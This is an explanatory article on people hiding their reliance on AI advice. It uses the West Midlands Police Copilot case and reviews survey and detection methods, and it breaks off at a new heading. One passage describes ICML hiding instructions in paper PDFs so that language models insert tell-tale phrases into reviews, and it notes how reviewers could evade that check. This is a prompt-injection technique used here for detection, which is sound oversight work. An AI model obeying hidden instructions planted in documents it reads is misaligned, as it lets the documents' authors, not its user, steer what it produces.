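# Undisclosed reliance on AI advice and accountable human oversight

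## What undisclosed reliance on AI advice is and why it matters for oversight

Undisclosed reliance on AI advice occurs when a person lets an AI system change or settle a decision that is formally their own, without the knowledge of the people entitled to know. The system may be a chatbot, a risk score or a feature of ordinary office software, and it is called an *AI advisor* here if someone consults it before deciding. Much of this reliance is harmless, such as when a manager asks a chatbot to shorten a memo. It becomes a problem for oversight when a law, court or employer relies on a named person having thought about the matter. A supervisor who does not know that an AI system supplied part of the reasoning is likely to check the wrong things and question the wrong person.

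### The West Midlands Police case

An unusually well-documented example comes from Birmingham, England, where the football club Aston Villa was to host the Israeli side Maccabi Tel Aviv in a European competition in November 2025. Birmingham City Council controls safety at such matches through a certificate, and a safety advisory group of local agencies and councillors advises it. On 16 October the group decided to ban all Maccabi fans from the match. Such bans are rare, and the prime minister publicly called this one wrong. The Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, investigated the decision. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the committee called West Midlands Police's input "the main driver of the decision".

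The police at first planned to host the away fans. Officers changed their minds because of what they believed about the disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier, when Maccabi played Ajax. They came to believe that Maccabi fans attack residents, unlike ordinary hooligans, who fight rival supporters. The Home Affairs Committee found no evidence for that view of the fans as a whole. It also saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam originated in a query to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Copilot was also the source of a false claim that Maccabi had played West Ham United in London on 9 November 2023. Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day.

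In a letter to the committee's chair, Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, gave a dated account of how the invented match entered the force's planning. The force's intelligence manager ran the Copilot search on 5 September to find when Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom. He emailed the results the same day to the silver commander, the officer in charge of tactics, who noted the match in his plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager told the first "gold" meeting, where senior officers set the strategy, about the match. It then appeared in a written document of 23 October for the safety group. Nobody had looked up the fixture in the nearly seven weeks since the search.

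The Amsterdam claims are harder to trace. The safety group first met on 7 October, and two days later its chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander replied by letter on 10 October. The Home Affairs Committee found that the letter drew partly on an AI search, but it did not publish which sentences came from Copilot. The letter included a claim that people "were thrown into the river". The chief inspector of constabulary, who inspects police forces for the government, later checked this claim with the Dutch police. Cooke (2026) reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that, according to the Dutch police, one person, a Maccabi supporter, had ended up in a canal, apparently at the hands of a pro-Palestinian group. The fuller report that the police wrote for the safety group after the letter said that Maccabi fans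 had thrown "innocent members of the public" into the river.

On 1 December, Craig Guildford told MPs that the West Ham match was the result of "some social media scraping". When an MP suggested that the force had done an AI search, he answered "No, not at all", according to the UK Parliament's transcript. On 6 January he said "We do not use AI" and explained that an officer had found nothing in the football intelligence system and had simply googled it, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The chair asked whether that meant Google's AI function. Guildford said he had been told it was just a Google search, and Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable, added that "AI was not used". By his own account, Guildford learned about Copilot three days later. On 12 January he wrote to correct the record, conceding that the fixture "arose as result of a use of Microsoft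 Copilot", as quoted in Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the chief constable, Guildford, did not intentionally mislead it. It had seen evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told him or O'Hara about it. But the committee was scathing about his failure to find out, which it said showed "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". By 6 January, people inside the force had disclosed the AI use, and MPs had asked about AI five weeks earlier. His flat statement is also hard to reconcile with the minutes of an earlier meeting, quoted by The Jewish Chronicle, in which an assistant chief constable said that a policy on access to Copilot and its permitted uses already existed.

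The committee also had a separate complaint about notes. On 1 October a chief inspector spoke by video to Dutch commanders about the Amsterdam match. Nobody recorded the call. He took handwritten notes, turned them into an email on 9 October, the same day that the safety group's chair asked for a better rationale, and did not keep the originals. The Dutch police later disputed much of what the force said about Amsterdam. An outsider trying to find out whether a claim came from a Dutch commander, from Copilot or from an officer's guesswork therefore has only that email as a record of the call.

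AI hallucination explains only some of the errors. Both the Home Affairs Committee and Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and traced only the West Ham match to Copilot. Others appear to be human errors. The report gave the silver commander's own estimate of 5,000 Dutch officers as fact, and its "several" injured officers turned out to be one with hearing loss. The errors about Amsterdam all made the fans or the disorder look worse. The people who received Copilot's output were not inclined to check it.

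It is also unclear how far the AI material influenced the decision. The invented match had been in the planning papers since September, when the police still expected to host the fans, so it is very unlikely to have been decisive. The Amsterdam claims are more likely to have had an effect. Cooke found that the oral briefing on 16 October, the day of the ban, did not repeat the inaccuracies in the gold commander's letter, but thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they made their recommendation. The written report, which included the invented match, came eight days after the ban, although the group's chair had promised to use it for "a wholly fresh consideration".

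Guildford retired in January 2026. His acting successor stopped the force's use of Copilot "until further notice", The Jewish Chronicle reported, and the suspension was still in place in early March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). On 26 August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, said it was investigating five people, three of them for possible gross misconduct: Guildford, a senior officer who led the compiling of the written report, and a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer, and there seems to have been no outcome by early December.

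### From the AI advisor to the overseer

AI advice normally passes through several people before anyone can challenge it. A person consults an AI advisor's output. A *signatory* then issues the decision in their own name, and others expect them to answer for it. An *overseer*, such as an auditor, regulator, court or manager, has the standing to ask how the decision was made. The person who consults the AI is often also the signatory, as when a doctor or caseworker works alone, but in a large organisation they are often different people.

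In Birmingham, the intelligence manager consulted Copilot. The gold and silver commanders put the results into documents issued under their authority, and the chief constable defended those documents. The safety group complicates this chain because it was supposed to act as an overseer by testing the police advice, and then acted as a signatory when its chair issued the ban. The Home Affairs Committee thought the group tested the advice badly. The group accepted the police recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards.

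Officers passed on the invented match and at some point stopped mentioning where it came from, though exactly when is not public. Guildford wrote that the silver commander received the results by email on the day of the search, but did not say whether the email named Copilot. By late October the match appeared in the written report as fact, and the two most senior officers did not know its origin. That information had been lost between the person who used the AI and the people who answered for the result. The same thing happened in January, when people in the force knew Copilot had been used but nobody briefed the chief constable.

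Questioning the signatory can therefore fail to reveal AI use. The MPs asked Guildford about it on two occasions, and he gave a wrong answer both times. They found that he had not known the truth. He also told Cooke's inspectors that the force had used no AI in the report. The inspectors learned otherwise from another interviewee, who called the match "an AI hallucination". Overseers who want to know about AI use should talk to whoever did the research.

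People also treat a claim differently when they don't know where it came from. An officer who reads "Copilot says Maccabi played West Ham in 2023" has a reason to look it up. If a colleague's briefing makes the same claim without mentioning Copilot, the claim carries the colleague's credibility. When MPs pressed Guildford on Amsterdam, he repeatedly answered that he had no reason to doubt the integrity of his chief inspector. That may have been true, but it didn't help establish which claims were sound.

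### Reliance, deference and the terms around them

*Reliance* means letting the AI's advice change or settle the decision, whether or not that is wise. A radiologist who looks at a scan again because a program flagged a shadow, and then changes the diagnosis, has relied on the program in a way that is good for patients. *Deference* is narrower and means adopting the advice without a judgement of one's own that could have led to a different result. Someone who reads an AI recommendation slowly and agrees with it has still deferred if nothing they might have noticed would have made them reject it.

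Accepting the claim about the West Ham match fits the definition of deference fairly well. Officers could have checked it quickly by looking at an old fixture list or calling the Metropolitan Police, who would have policed the game. When asked why nobody had called, Guildford told the MPs that the item was irrelevant. It is much less clear that anyone deferred to AI on the ban itself. The officers had real intelligence about threats in Birmingham, had spoken to the Dutch police, and had their own reasons for wanting to avoid trouble that evening. Someone can defer on a fact and still exercise judgement on the decision it informs. An investigator should establish early whether the question is about the fact or the decision.

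*Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Guildford's appearances before the committee outwardly met this definition, since he explained himself, MPs questioned him, and his career ended. But his explanation failed because he did not know how the claim had got into his force's papers. An overseer can still punish a signatory who lacks this knowledge, but will learn little from questioning them.

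A *human in the loop* is an arrangement in which a person must approve or make each decision that an AI system informs. Regulators and companies like it because it seems to keep responsibility with people. Nobody had designed such an arrangement around Copilot in Birmingham, but the false match still passed through at least four human stages between the search and the safety group. Adding a person does little if that person assumes somebody earlier checked. Human approval that exists on paper but does not catch the AI's errors is called *nominal oversight*.

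Last, an *audit trail* is the record from which an outsider can reconstruct how people reached a decision. The Birmingham force had only a partial one. When someone eventually checked, the force could use an email, a plan and the briefing at the gold meeting to date the progress of the West Ham match to the day, but it could not do the same for the Dutch call because the notes were gone. Cooke also found that officers had written up some key records long after the events, and that some material in the written report had never gone through the force's intelligence structure, which was supposed to validate it.

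### Omission, concealment and denial

People can keep AI use from an overseer in different ways, and a fair investigator will not treat them alike.

*Omission* is not mentioning the AI's advice when nobody has asked about it. The person drafts the assessment with a chatbot and hands it in without saying so. They may think the chatbot's help is too trivial to mention, or may not know that anyone expects to be told. *Concealment* is actively hiding the AI's role, for example by deleting the chat history or crediting the AI's claim to a website or a colleague. *Denial* is a false answer to a direct question about it. A denial isn't always a lie, because the person may believe their answer.

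The published evidence in the Birmingham case shows omission and denial by different people. Whoever knew about Copilot in September and October did not tell the chief officers, who then told Parliament it had not been used. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford honestly believed this. The public heard two false accounts before the true one, but the evidence so far does not establish that the police covered up their use of AI. The destroyed notes look bad, but they concerned the Dutch call, and neither the committee nor Cooke found that the chief inspector destroyed them to hide anything. The conduct investigation may yet find more.

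None of the three proves deference. A benefits officer might ask a chatbot whether a claimant qualifies, read the file for an hour, find that the chatbot has misread the rules, and decide the other way. If her employer bans chatbots, she has good reason to keep quiet and may well lie if asked. She would then have broken a rule and deceived her manager, but she would still have done the thinking that the job requires. Her silence is evidence that she fears the consequences of using the chatbot, not that she approved a decision without judging it herself.

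The reverse error is probably more tempting, because disclosure looks like good conduct. The officer at the next desk might tick a box marked "AI-assisted" on every file, accept every recommendation within seconds and never open the documents. His manager would know that he used AI but not whether anyone had decided the case. A disclosure rule would catch the first officer but not this one.

Disclosure still matters because it shows overseers what to check. If the safety group had known that a line in the police report came from a chatbot, a member could have checked it on a phone and rejected it within a minute. But knowing the source would not have shown whether the officer responsible for the line had thought about it.

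### Trusting machines too much and too little

Arguments about oversight often use three terms from research on how people use automated advice. The first, *automation bias*, is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking and thinking for oneself. It leads people to act on wrong outputs and to miss problems the system failed to flag.

*Algorithm appreciation* is people's tendency to give the same recommendation more weight when they believe it came from an algorithm than when they believe it came from a person. This can be reasonable, since algorithms are better than people at some tasks. It becomes a fault when people give the algorithm's advice more weight than its record justifies.

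*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to avoid a machine's advice even where it outperforms the human alternative, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. An averse reviewer may reject good recommendations, and observers can mistake this for independent judgment.

Automation bias may explain how the intelligence manager in Birmingham treated the Copilot result, though no public account describes how that person weighed it. It cannot explain why anyone further along accepted the result without knowing that Copilot was involved. Those people trusted a colleague and a process, so training them to be wary of chatbots would not have led them to question it.

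### What an overseer has to find out

An overseer who reviews a decision after it has been made must answer five questions. Each requires different evidence, and answering one seldom answers the next.

1. *Was AI used?* In Birmingham it took 39 days from the first direct question in Parliament until the chief constable learned the answer. The force already had it.
2. *Did the person defer?* This turns on what the person knew, what they checked and whether anything could have changed their mind. An admission of AI use leaves all of that open.
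3. *Does the record show it?* A record can preserve a claim perfectly and lose its source, as the police papers appear to have done with the West Ham match.
4. *Who answers for it?* The local police and crime commissioner, the elected official who holds the force to account, told MPs that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police" and that accountability lay with the safety group. The conduct investigators are looking at four police officers, serving or former, and one member of police staff.
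5. *Would the person have caught an error?* The West Ham match is one error that nobody caught. It cannot supply a *catch rate*, the share of wrong AI recommendations that a reviewer rejects, because nobody knows how many other bad Copilot answers staff in the same force spotted and threw away.

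## How to estimate how often reliance on AI is hidden

An overseer judging one case can ask whether anyone used AI in it, but someone responsible for thousands of decisions first needs to estimate how often reliance on AI is hidden, because that rate determines how much checking is worth paying for. The Birmingham case doesn't provide a rate, because nobody knows how many correct Copilot answers went unnoticed into other police documents.

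Researchers have asked people directly about their own behaviour, asked indirectly so that it is safer to answer honestly, or looked for marks that an AI system has left in the finished work. The published figures range from about 1% to 81%, mostly because the studies measure different things. Nearly all the figures are for office workers, students or academic reviewers.

### Asking people about themselves

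The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2025) and the University of Melbourne ran the largest direct survey, of 48,340 people. WalkMe (2025), which sells on-screen guidance for workplace software, surveyed Americans who use AI in their jobs and published the following year's round in *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026). The consultancy Deloitte UK surveyed 25,000 British workers between 7 May and 10 June 2026, according to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*.

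| Sponsor and date | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG and University of Melbourne, 2024–25 | 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 32,000 of them workers | Hiding AI use and presenting AI-made work as one's own | 57% |
| WalkMe, July 2025 | 1,000 US workers who use AI | Claiming not to use AI, to avoid judgement | 49% |
| WalkMe, June 2026 | 2,037 US workers who use AI | Passing off AI-generated work as one's own | 32.5% |
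| Deloitte UK, May–June 2026 | 25,000 UK workers | Using generative AI without the employer's knowledge | 31% |

The third column summarizes what people admitted and doesn't quote the survey questions. Neither WalkMe release includes the question text. KPMG often combines several answers into one percentage. For example, its figure for how many people think AI regulation is adequate combines four statements. Anyone quoting the 57% in an audit should check which items and answer options went into it.

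The percentages are also shares of different groups. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, 58% of the workers in the KPMG study intentionally use AI at work. The 57% is almost certainly a share of those users, because if it were a share of all workers, practically every user would have to be hiding their use. That makes it about a third of all workers.

The Deloitte figure is also smaller as a share of all workers. Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*, reported that 63% of the British workers had used generative AI for work. According to TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’*, the 31% is a share of those users, so it comes to about one worker in five. WalkMe's figures can't be converted to a share of all workers because it screened out everyone who doesn't use AI.

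Wording makes an even bigger difference. In a survey of 2,003 UK employees that Microsoft commissioned in October 2025, 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work (Neowin, *Shadow AI use by UK employees saves billions*). When Deloitte surveyed a similar population the following spring, almost one in ten had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of (Claims Journal, *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 2026). If an employer has never mentioned AI, employees who use ChatGPT at work count towards Microsoft's figure but perhaps not Deloitte's, because the employer has neither approved nor banned it.

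Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because Microsoft's 71% is higher than the share of Deloitte's respondents who had used generative AI for work at all, even though Microsoft's survey was earlier. The two samples must also differ, or the respondents understood "AI tools" differently.

Questions about telling the boss vary just as much. HRreview's *Most workers ‘hide their AI use as training gap widens’* reported that 81% of weekly AI users did not always disclose their use, based on a survey of 2,000 UK employees by the training-software firm Cornerstone. A woman who told her manager nine times out of ten would be in that 81%. *Third of workers coy about revealing their use of AI, says survey* (Booth, 2025) reported that 33% did not discuss their AI use with their bosses, based on an Ipsos poll of more than 1,500 British workers.

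Some of the people in these figures just don't mention their AI use, often harmlessly, rather than deliberately concealing it. In a survey of 500 American adults, 57% of those aged 45 to 60 said they didn't disclose their AI use simply because they saw no need to, according to BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work*.

Sponsors have an interest in the results. Microsoft sells AI assistants to companies, and alongside the 71% it quoted its UK chief executive saying that "only enterprise-grade AI" gives employees what they want with the security that organisations demand. Cornerstone, which sells training software, found a training gap. WalkMe, which makes guidance that is built into workers' tools, found that workers want such guidance. This doesn't show that anyone falsified a number, but a sponsor chooses which questions to pay for and which results to headline.

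Surveys about hidden reliance on AI also have the faults of ordinary surveys. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (2024) lists several, including people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever they think and to pick a good-enough answer instead of the accurate one. Both are likely in a long online questionnaire about AI.

The biggest limitation for an overseer is that none of these headline figures measures whether the AI changed anything. Someone who had a chatbot fix the commas in a memo can give the same answer as someone who had it decide an insurance claim.

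### Did concealment fall between 2025 and 2026?

WalkMe reported that the share of workers passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. Chance is not a good explanation for this 16-point drop, because the margin of error on the difference would be just under 4 points for random samples the size of WalkMe's.

It is less clear that WalkMe compared equivalent figures. In 2025 it described its 49% as people who had claimed not to use AI, while Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘AI shame’ is running rampant in the corporate sector*, described the same result as "hiding". Similar figures for Generation Z workers suggest that both descriptions come from a single question. WalkMe wrote that 62% of them had hidden their use, and Lichtenberg wrote that 62.6% had pretended AI-assisted work was all their own effort. WalkMe probably asked about this pretence and summarised it loosely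 the first time.

Even if the question stayed the same, the drop from 48.7% to 32.5% is odd, because someone who "has passed off" AI work in 2025 has still done so in 2026. In a fixed group of people, the share who have ever done something can't go down. New AI users could lower the share, but they would explain the whole drop only if the number of American workers using AI had grown by half in eleven months and none of the new users had ever passed off AI work. So unless the question had a time limit, either many people must have answered differently from how similar people answered a year earlier, or the sample changed.

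The sample may well have changed. WalkMe balanced the 2025 respondents by age, gender, industry, company size and seniority, but mentioned no such balancing in 2026. Young workers admit to hiding AI use much more often, so a sample with fewer of them would produce a lower figure. The share who said they had pretended to know AI in a meeting fell by almost exactly the same amount, from 45.2% to 28.3%. Both admissions are embarrassing, so one would expect both figures to fall if the 2026 respondents were simply less inclined to admit things.

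WalkMe attributes the fall in admissions to workers becoming more comfortable. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, thought the lying had become unnecessary. Either explanation could be true even if managers learn no more than before. A worker who now sees AI drafting as normal may stop thinking of it as "passing off" and still not mention it. The fall is real, but it is weak evidence that people hide less. Deloitte plans to repeat its survey every six months, which should give a better trend if the wording stays the same.

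### How honest are the answers?

People who hide something from their boss may also hide it from a survey. Survey researchers call the tendency to give answers that make one look good *social desirability bias*. The best evidence on its size comes from studies that compared each person's answer with a record of what that person did. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) collected these studies in *The Social Desirability Atlas* and found none on AI use, but many on other things people would rather not admit.

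The errors range from small to very large. Norwegian election surveys agree with the official register of who voted 96% of the time, but in a study of businesses in Uganda, 85% of tax evaders denied evading tax. Some direct surveys of social security fraud and cheating also found less than half the true amount.

Hidden AI use could fall anywhere in that range, depending on the workplace. A lawyer whose firm encourages chatbots risks a little embarrassment by admitting to using one, but a police employee whose force forbids them risks her job. Her answer is likely to be about as reliable as a tax evader's answer about taxes. A direct survey will therefore probably underestimate hidden AI use most where the rules are strictest, so a low figure from a workplace with a ban is weak evidence that hidden use is rare there.

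Some people exaggerate their AI use, so a direct figure is not always a minimum. Lichtenberg reported in 2025 that 28.4% of Generation Z workers overstate their use to some audiences, and 13.5% understate it to others. In a company whose managers keep praising AI, a survey could overcount use while still undercounting concealment.

An organisation can reduce the bias in its own survey a little by running it online, where people seem to be more candid than on the phone. Respondents also have good reason to distrust promises of anonymity. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, gender and date of birth together can identify 87% of Americans. In a department of forty, job grade and length of service might do the same, so a manager who wants honest answers should leave those questions out. A short neutral opening such as "People vary in how they use AI for casework" may also help,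 though the evidence for that technique is mixed.

### Asking about other people

People who won't admit to something may still say that others do it. So in *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 University of Chicago students the same questions about themselves and their peers. About 60% said they used AI, while the figure for peers was about 90%.

The researchers concluded that shame was an important cause of the gap. In a separate online survey, they asked 98 undergraduates to explain the gap, and some replied that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the coursework, according to The Hechinger Report. If the researchers are right, the true rate is well above 60%.

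But the students may have overestimated how much their classmates use AI. AI use is easy to see on a campus because people talk about ChatGPT and leave it open on their screens. One student thought a small group of heavy users had led everyone else to assume most people rely on it. The Hechinger Report compared this with research finding that students often overestimate how much their classmates drink.

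The two percentages also measure different things. As The Hechinger Report described the result, 90% of students believed that *the average student* uses AI, which is different from estimating that 90% of students use it. If exactly 60% of students used AI, the typical student would be a user, and everyone who said so would be right. The 30-point gap could therefore arise without anyone lying or being mistaken.

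The students also estimated how often they and others use AI, and that comparison is more reliable. Imas said in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that the most common answer for themselves was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for others was four to five days. The yes-or-no wording can't explain a gap that wide, but students may have overestimated other people's use. The study is therefore good evidence that self-reports and peer reports disagree, but it can't show how much of the difference is concealment.

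The method would probably do worse in an office. Bursztyn and colleagues note that it works best when people know their circle well and the people in it are alike. A caseworker may know what the colleague at the next desk does, but she is unlikely to know this about forty colleagues working from home, and will fill in the rest from gossip.

### Flipping a coin

*Randomised response* lets people answer truthfully without giving themselves away. Warner proposed it in 1965, and the simplest version needs only a coin.

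Suppose an agency has 400 caseworkers and wants to know how many have used an AI system in a decision without telling anyone. Each caseworker flips a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. Because a "yes" could just mean the coin landed heads, no manager can hold it against anyone.

Say 280 of the 400, or 70%, answer "yes". About 200 people should have got heads, and they account for 200 of the yeses. The other 80 must have come from the 200 or so people who got tails and told the truth. 80 out of 200 is 40%, and since the coin chose those people at random, 40% is also the estimate for the whole agency. If *p* is the true share and *y* the share who say "yes", then

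*y* = ½ + ½*p*, so *p* = 2*y* − 1 = 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise, because half of the answers contain no information. The 95% margin of error on the 70% is about 4.5 points, and doubling *y* to get *p* doubles the margin to about 9 points, so the true share is probably between 31% and 49%. If the same 400 people all answered a direct question honestly, the margin would be about 5 points. The agency would need 1,400 caseworkers to get the same precision with the coin.

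The protection isn't perfect either. If 40% of the staff are hidden users, someone who says "yes" has a 57% chance of being one, while someone who says "no" avoids suspicion because only non-users are supposed to say it. A nervous caseworker who gets heads may therefore say "no" anyway. If one in ten of the people with heads did that, the share of yeses would fall to 65% and the estimate from 40% to 30%. If enough people did it, the estimate would be negative.

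### Hiding the answer in a list

A *list experiment* doesn't need a coin. The researcher randomly splits people into two groups and shows one group a list of harmless statements, such as "I like coffee" or "I own a pet". The other group sees the same list plus the sensitive statement. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.3, the difference of 0.5 means that the sensitive statement is true of about half of the people.

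Nguyen and Goto, in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, asked Vietnamese undergraduates indirectly about cheating with AI and found almost three times as much as a direct question did. This is some of the clearest evidence that people conceal AI use even from researchers. But the students who cheated had probably broken a rule with real penalties, so the ratio shouldn't be applied to offices where AI is allowed.

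The sensitive statement in a list experiment needs to be worded as carefully as a direct question, because the list protects the respondent but can't fix a statement that is too broad. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared direct questioning with a list experiment among 2,500 people who take paid online studies. They asked 504 people directly and put 1,996 in a double list experiment, in which everyone sees two lists and the sensitive statement is on one of them. The statement was "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study" (Prolific is the platform that recruited them). The researchers pointed out that this covers any AI help a person has ever had with a study, including help that the study allowed.

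### When indirect questions mislead

Researchers have often judged these methods by whether they produce higher numbers than direct questions, which they usually do. One analysis that pooled many studies found that randomised response raised reports of stigmatised behaviour by 11 points on average. But a higher number is only better if the extra yeses are true, and some come from people who misunderstood the instructions.

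Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against what each person had done, and in both the lists were less accurate than direct questions. In the Ugandan tax study, the false positive rate was about 18% with the list and 5% with a direct question. In a study of voting, respondents seem to have given a plausible number without really counting. More studies have checked randomised response in this way, and it performed poorly in many of them.

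These errors matter most where hidden use is rare. Suppose 5% of judges at a court have hidden their use of AI, and a tenth of the others misunderstand the instructions in a way that makes them look like users. The estimate would be nearly 15%, and about two thirds of that would come from judges who misunderstood the instructions.

Elaborate protection can also frighten people, because someone who has to flip a coin before answering a question may conclude that the question is dangerous. In one set of experiments, fewer than 23% of respondents trusted that randomised response kept them anonymous, although more than 79% said they fully understood it. An agency that uses this method should therefore ask a random half of its staff directly and compare the results. With 400 people, the two figures would have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

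### Looking for traces: the ICML test

The third approach doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. The best example is from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a large AI conference where researchers review each other's papers. For its 2026 meeting, ICML assigned reviewers one of two policies. Policy A banned large language models, the systems behind chatbots, at every stage of reviewing, except for incidental use in tools like spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish the writing, but not to judge the paper. For example, a reviewer under Policy B could ask a chatbot to explain a theorem, but not to list the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

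Reviewers stated which policy they preferred. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A, so the reviewers under Policy A's ban had chosen it or said they were happy with either policy.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then tested the ban. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the form would usually submit both phrases without noticing.

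There are more than 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer is very unlikely to use the right two by accident. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation among all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001. They also read every flagged review, in case a reviewer had found the hidden text and was only commenting on it.

They flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. The conference deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those people. All 506 had agreed not to use AI, so the flagged reviews are firmer evidence of broken promises than any survey can give.

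The count of 795 is a lower bound. In the organisers' trials, most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time, but not always. The trick was also public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period, so a careful reviewer could strip out the instruction. Reviewers could also escape detection by rewording the chatbot's answer, or by describing the paper to it without uploading the file. Agarwal and colleagues thought the test might catch only the most careless cases.

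The organisers said the 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, which implies a total of around 80,000. That total includes reviews under Policy B, which often allowed AI use. The share of Policy A reviews would be more useful and must be higher than 1%, but the organisers did not say how many Policy A reviews there were. If half of all reviews came under Policy A, the test caught about 2% of them, and if a tenth did, it caught about 10%.

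The test also doesn't measure how much a reviewer relied on AI. It would flag both a reviewer who read the paper closely, reached a verdict and asked a chatbot to write it up, and one who read nothing. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly made no judgement about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Policy B's distinction between help with reading and help with judging matters most for accountability, but ICML took no action under that policy on the basis of the hidden phrases and published no figure for how many reviewers had used AI to help them judge.

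### Other traces

Few organisations can plant instructions in the documents their staff read, but many can see which websites staff visit. Claims Journal reported that Cyberhaven, a security firm that tracks data at hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees had used AI through personal accounts. Such records show what people did, whether or not they admit it, but they miss anything done on a private phone. An employment lawyer told Claims Journal that employers often lack evidence for that reason. Using a personal account also doesn't prove concealment, since the manager may know and not mind.

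Mistakes can also reveal hidden reliance on AI. The invented West Ham match exposed the use of Copilot in Birmingham because no human source would have contained it. But counting invented facts detects reliance only when the AI was wrong and nobody corrected it. As AI systems make fewer obvious mistakes, this count will fall even if people rely on them just as much.

### Getting from office surveys to real decisions

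None of these figures measures how often people hide their reliance on AI in consequential decisions. KPMG, WalkMe and Deloitte asked a broad range of workers about their work in general. ICML comes closest, because reviews help decide which papers a conference accepts, but the organisers measured AI use and not its effect on the verdict. A survey of how many judges, doctors, auditors or officials use AI would not provide the rate either, because it would include people who disclose their use, such as a doctor who looks up a drug interaction with a chatbot and says so in the notes.

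An overseer who needs to know how often reliance on AI is hidden will probably have to measure it, and should ask about decisions instead of people. Asking people whether they have ever hidden their use of AI can make the practice look common even where it is rare. If caseworkers each make 200 decisions a year, and each decision has a 1% chance of involving hidden reliance on AI, about 87% of caseworkers will have hidden it at least once by the end of the year, even though about 99% of decisions involved no hidden reliance.

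It is better to ask each person about the last decision they worked on. Did they consult an AI system? Did its answer change or settle any part of the outcome? Does the person who signed the decision know this, and does anyone who reviews it? Only someone who answers yes to the first two questions and no to either part of the third is describing undisclosed reliance. These questions should go to everyone who prepares decisions and to the signatories, who may know as little about the AI use as the chief officers in Birmingham did.

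The organisation can also check how candid its staff are by including a survey question whose overall answer it already knows. If its records show that 60% of staff opened the approved AI assistant last month but only 45% say so in the survey, then at least a quarter of the users failed to report something they were allowed to do, and they are unlikely to be more candid about things they were not allowed to do.

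## How to find out why people hide it

To decide what to do about hidden reliance on AI, an overseer needs to know why people hide it as well as how much they hide. A caseworker who keeps quiet because her agency bans chatbots may disclose her use if the ban is lifted. A colleague who thinks a chatbot is no more worth mentioning than a calculator still won't mention it.

People mostly hide their use of AI for one of five reasons: they fear being judged, they fear for their jobs, the rules are unclear or forbid it, they gain something from secrecy, or they see nothing to report. A signatory may also worry about legal liability. Most of the evidence comes from office workers, freelancers and students. The signs suggested below for recognising each reason are inferred from that evidence and have not been tested.

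### What people say when asked

The software company Ivanti asked office workers in six countries who hid their AI use why they did so. EMARKETER's *AI at work* reported these answers:

| Stated reason | Share of those who hide their use |
|---|---|
| They like having a "secret advantage" | 36% |
| Their boss might give them more work | 30% |
| Their job might be cut or reduced | 30% |
| Their skills might seem less valuable | 29% |
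| People might question their abilities | 27% |
| The public has a negative view of AI tools | 24% |
| They want to avoid the IT department's approval process | 21% |

The percentages add up to nearly 200, so the average person gave about two reasons. The secret advantage came first partly because it was a single option, while the fear of looking bad was split across at least two. Its first place therefore doesn't show that the secret advantage matters most.

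The list also has no option for people who see nothing to report, which was the most common answer among older workers in Slingshot's survey of 500 Americans. Workers aged 18 to 28 mostly gave other reasons. BetaNews reported that 47% worried about being judged and 44% about seeming to cut corners. These age differences are uncertain because each percentage may rest on fewer than 60 people, with a margin of error of about 13 points. That estimate assumes that the four age groups were equally large and that only the roughly 45% of surveyed employees who hid their use gave reasons.

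People who hide their AI use out of embarrassment may find it more comfortable to say "I didn't think it mattered." Experiments avoid relying on stated reasons by changing one thing, such as who can see the AI use, and observing what people do.

### Fear of being judged

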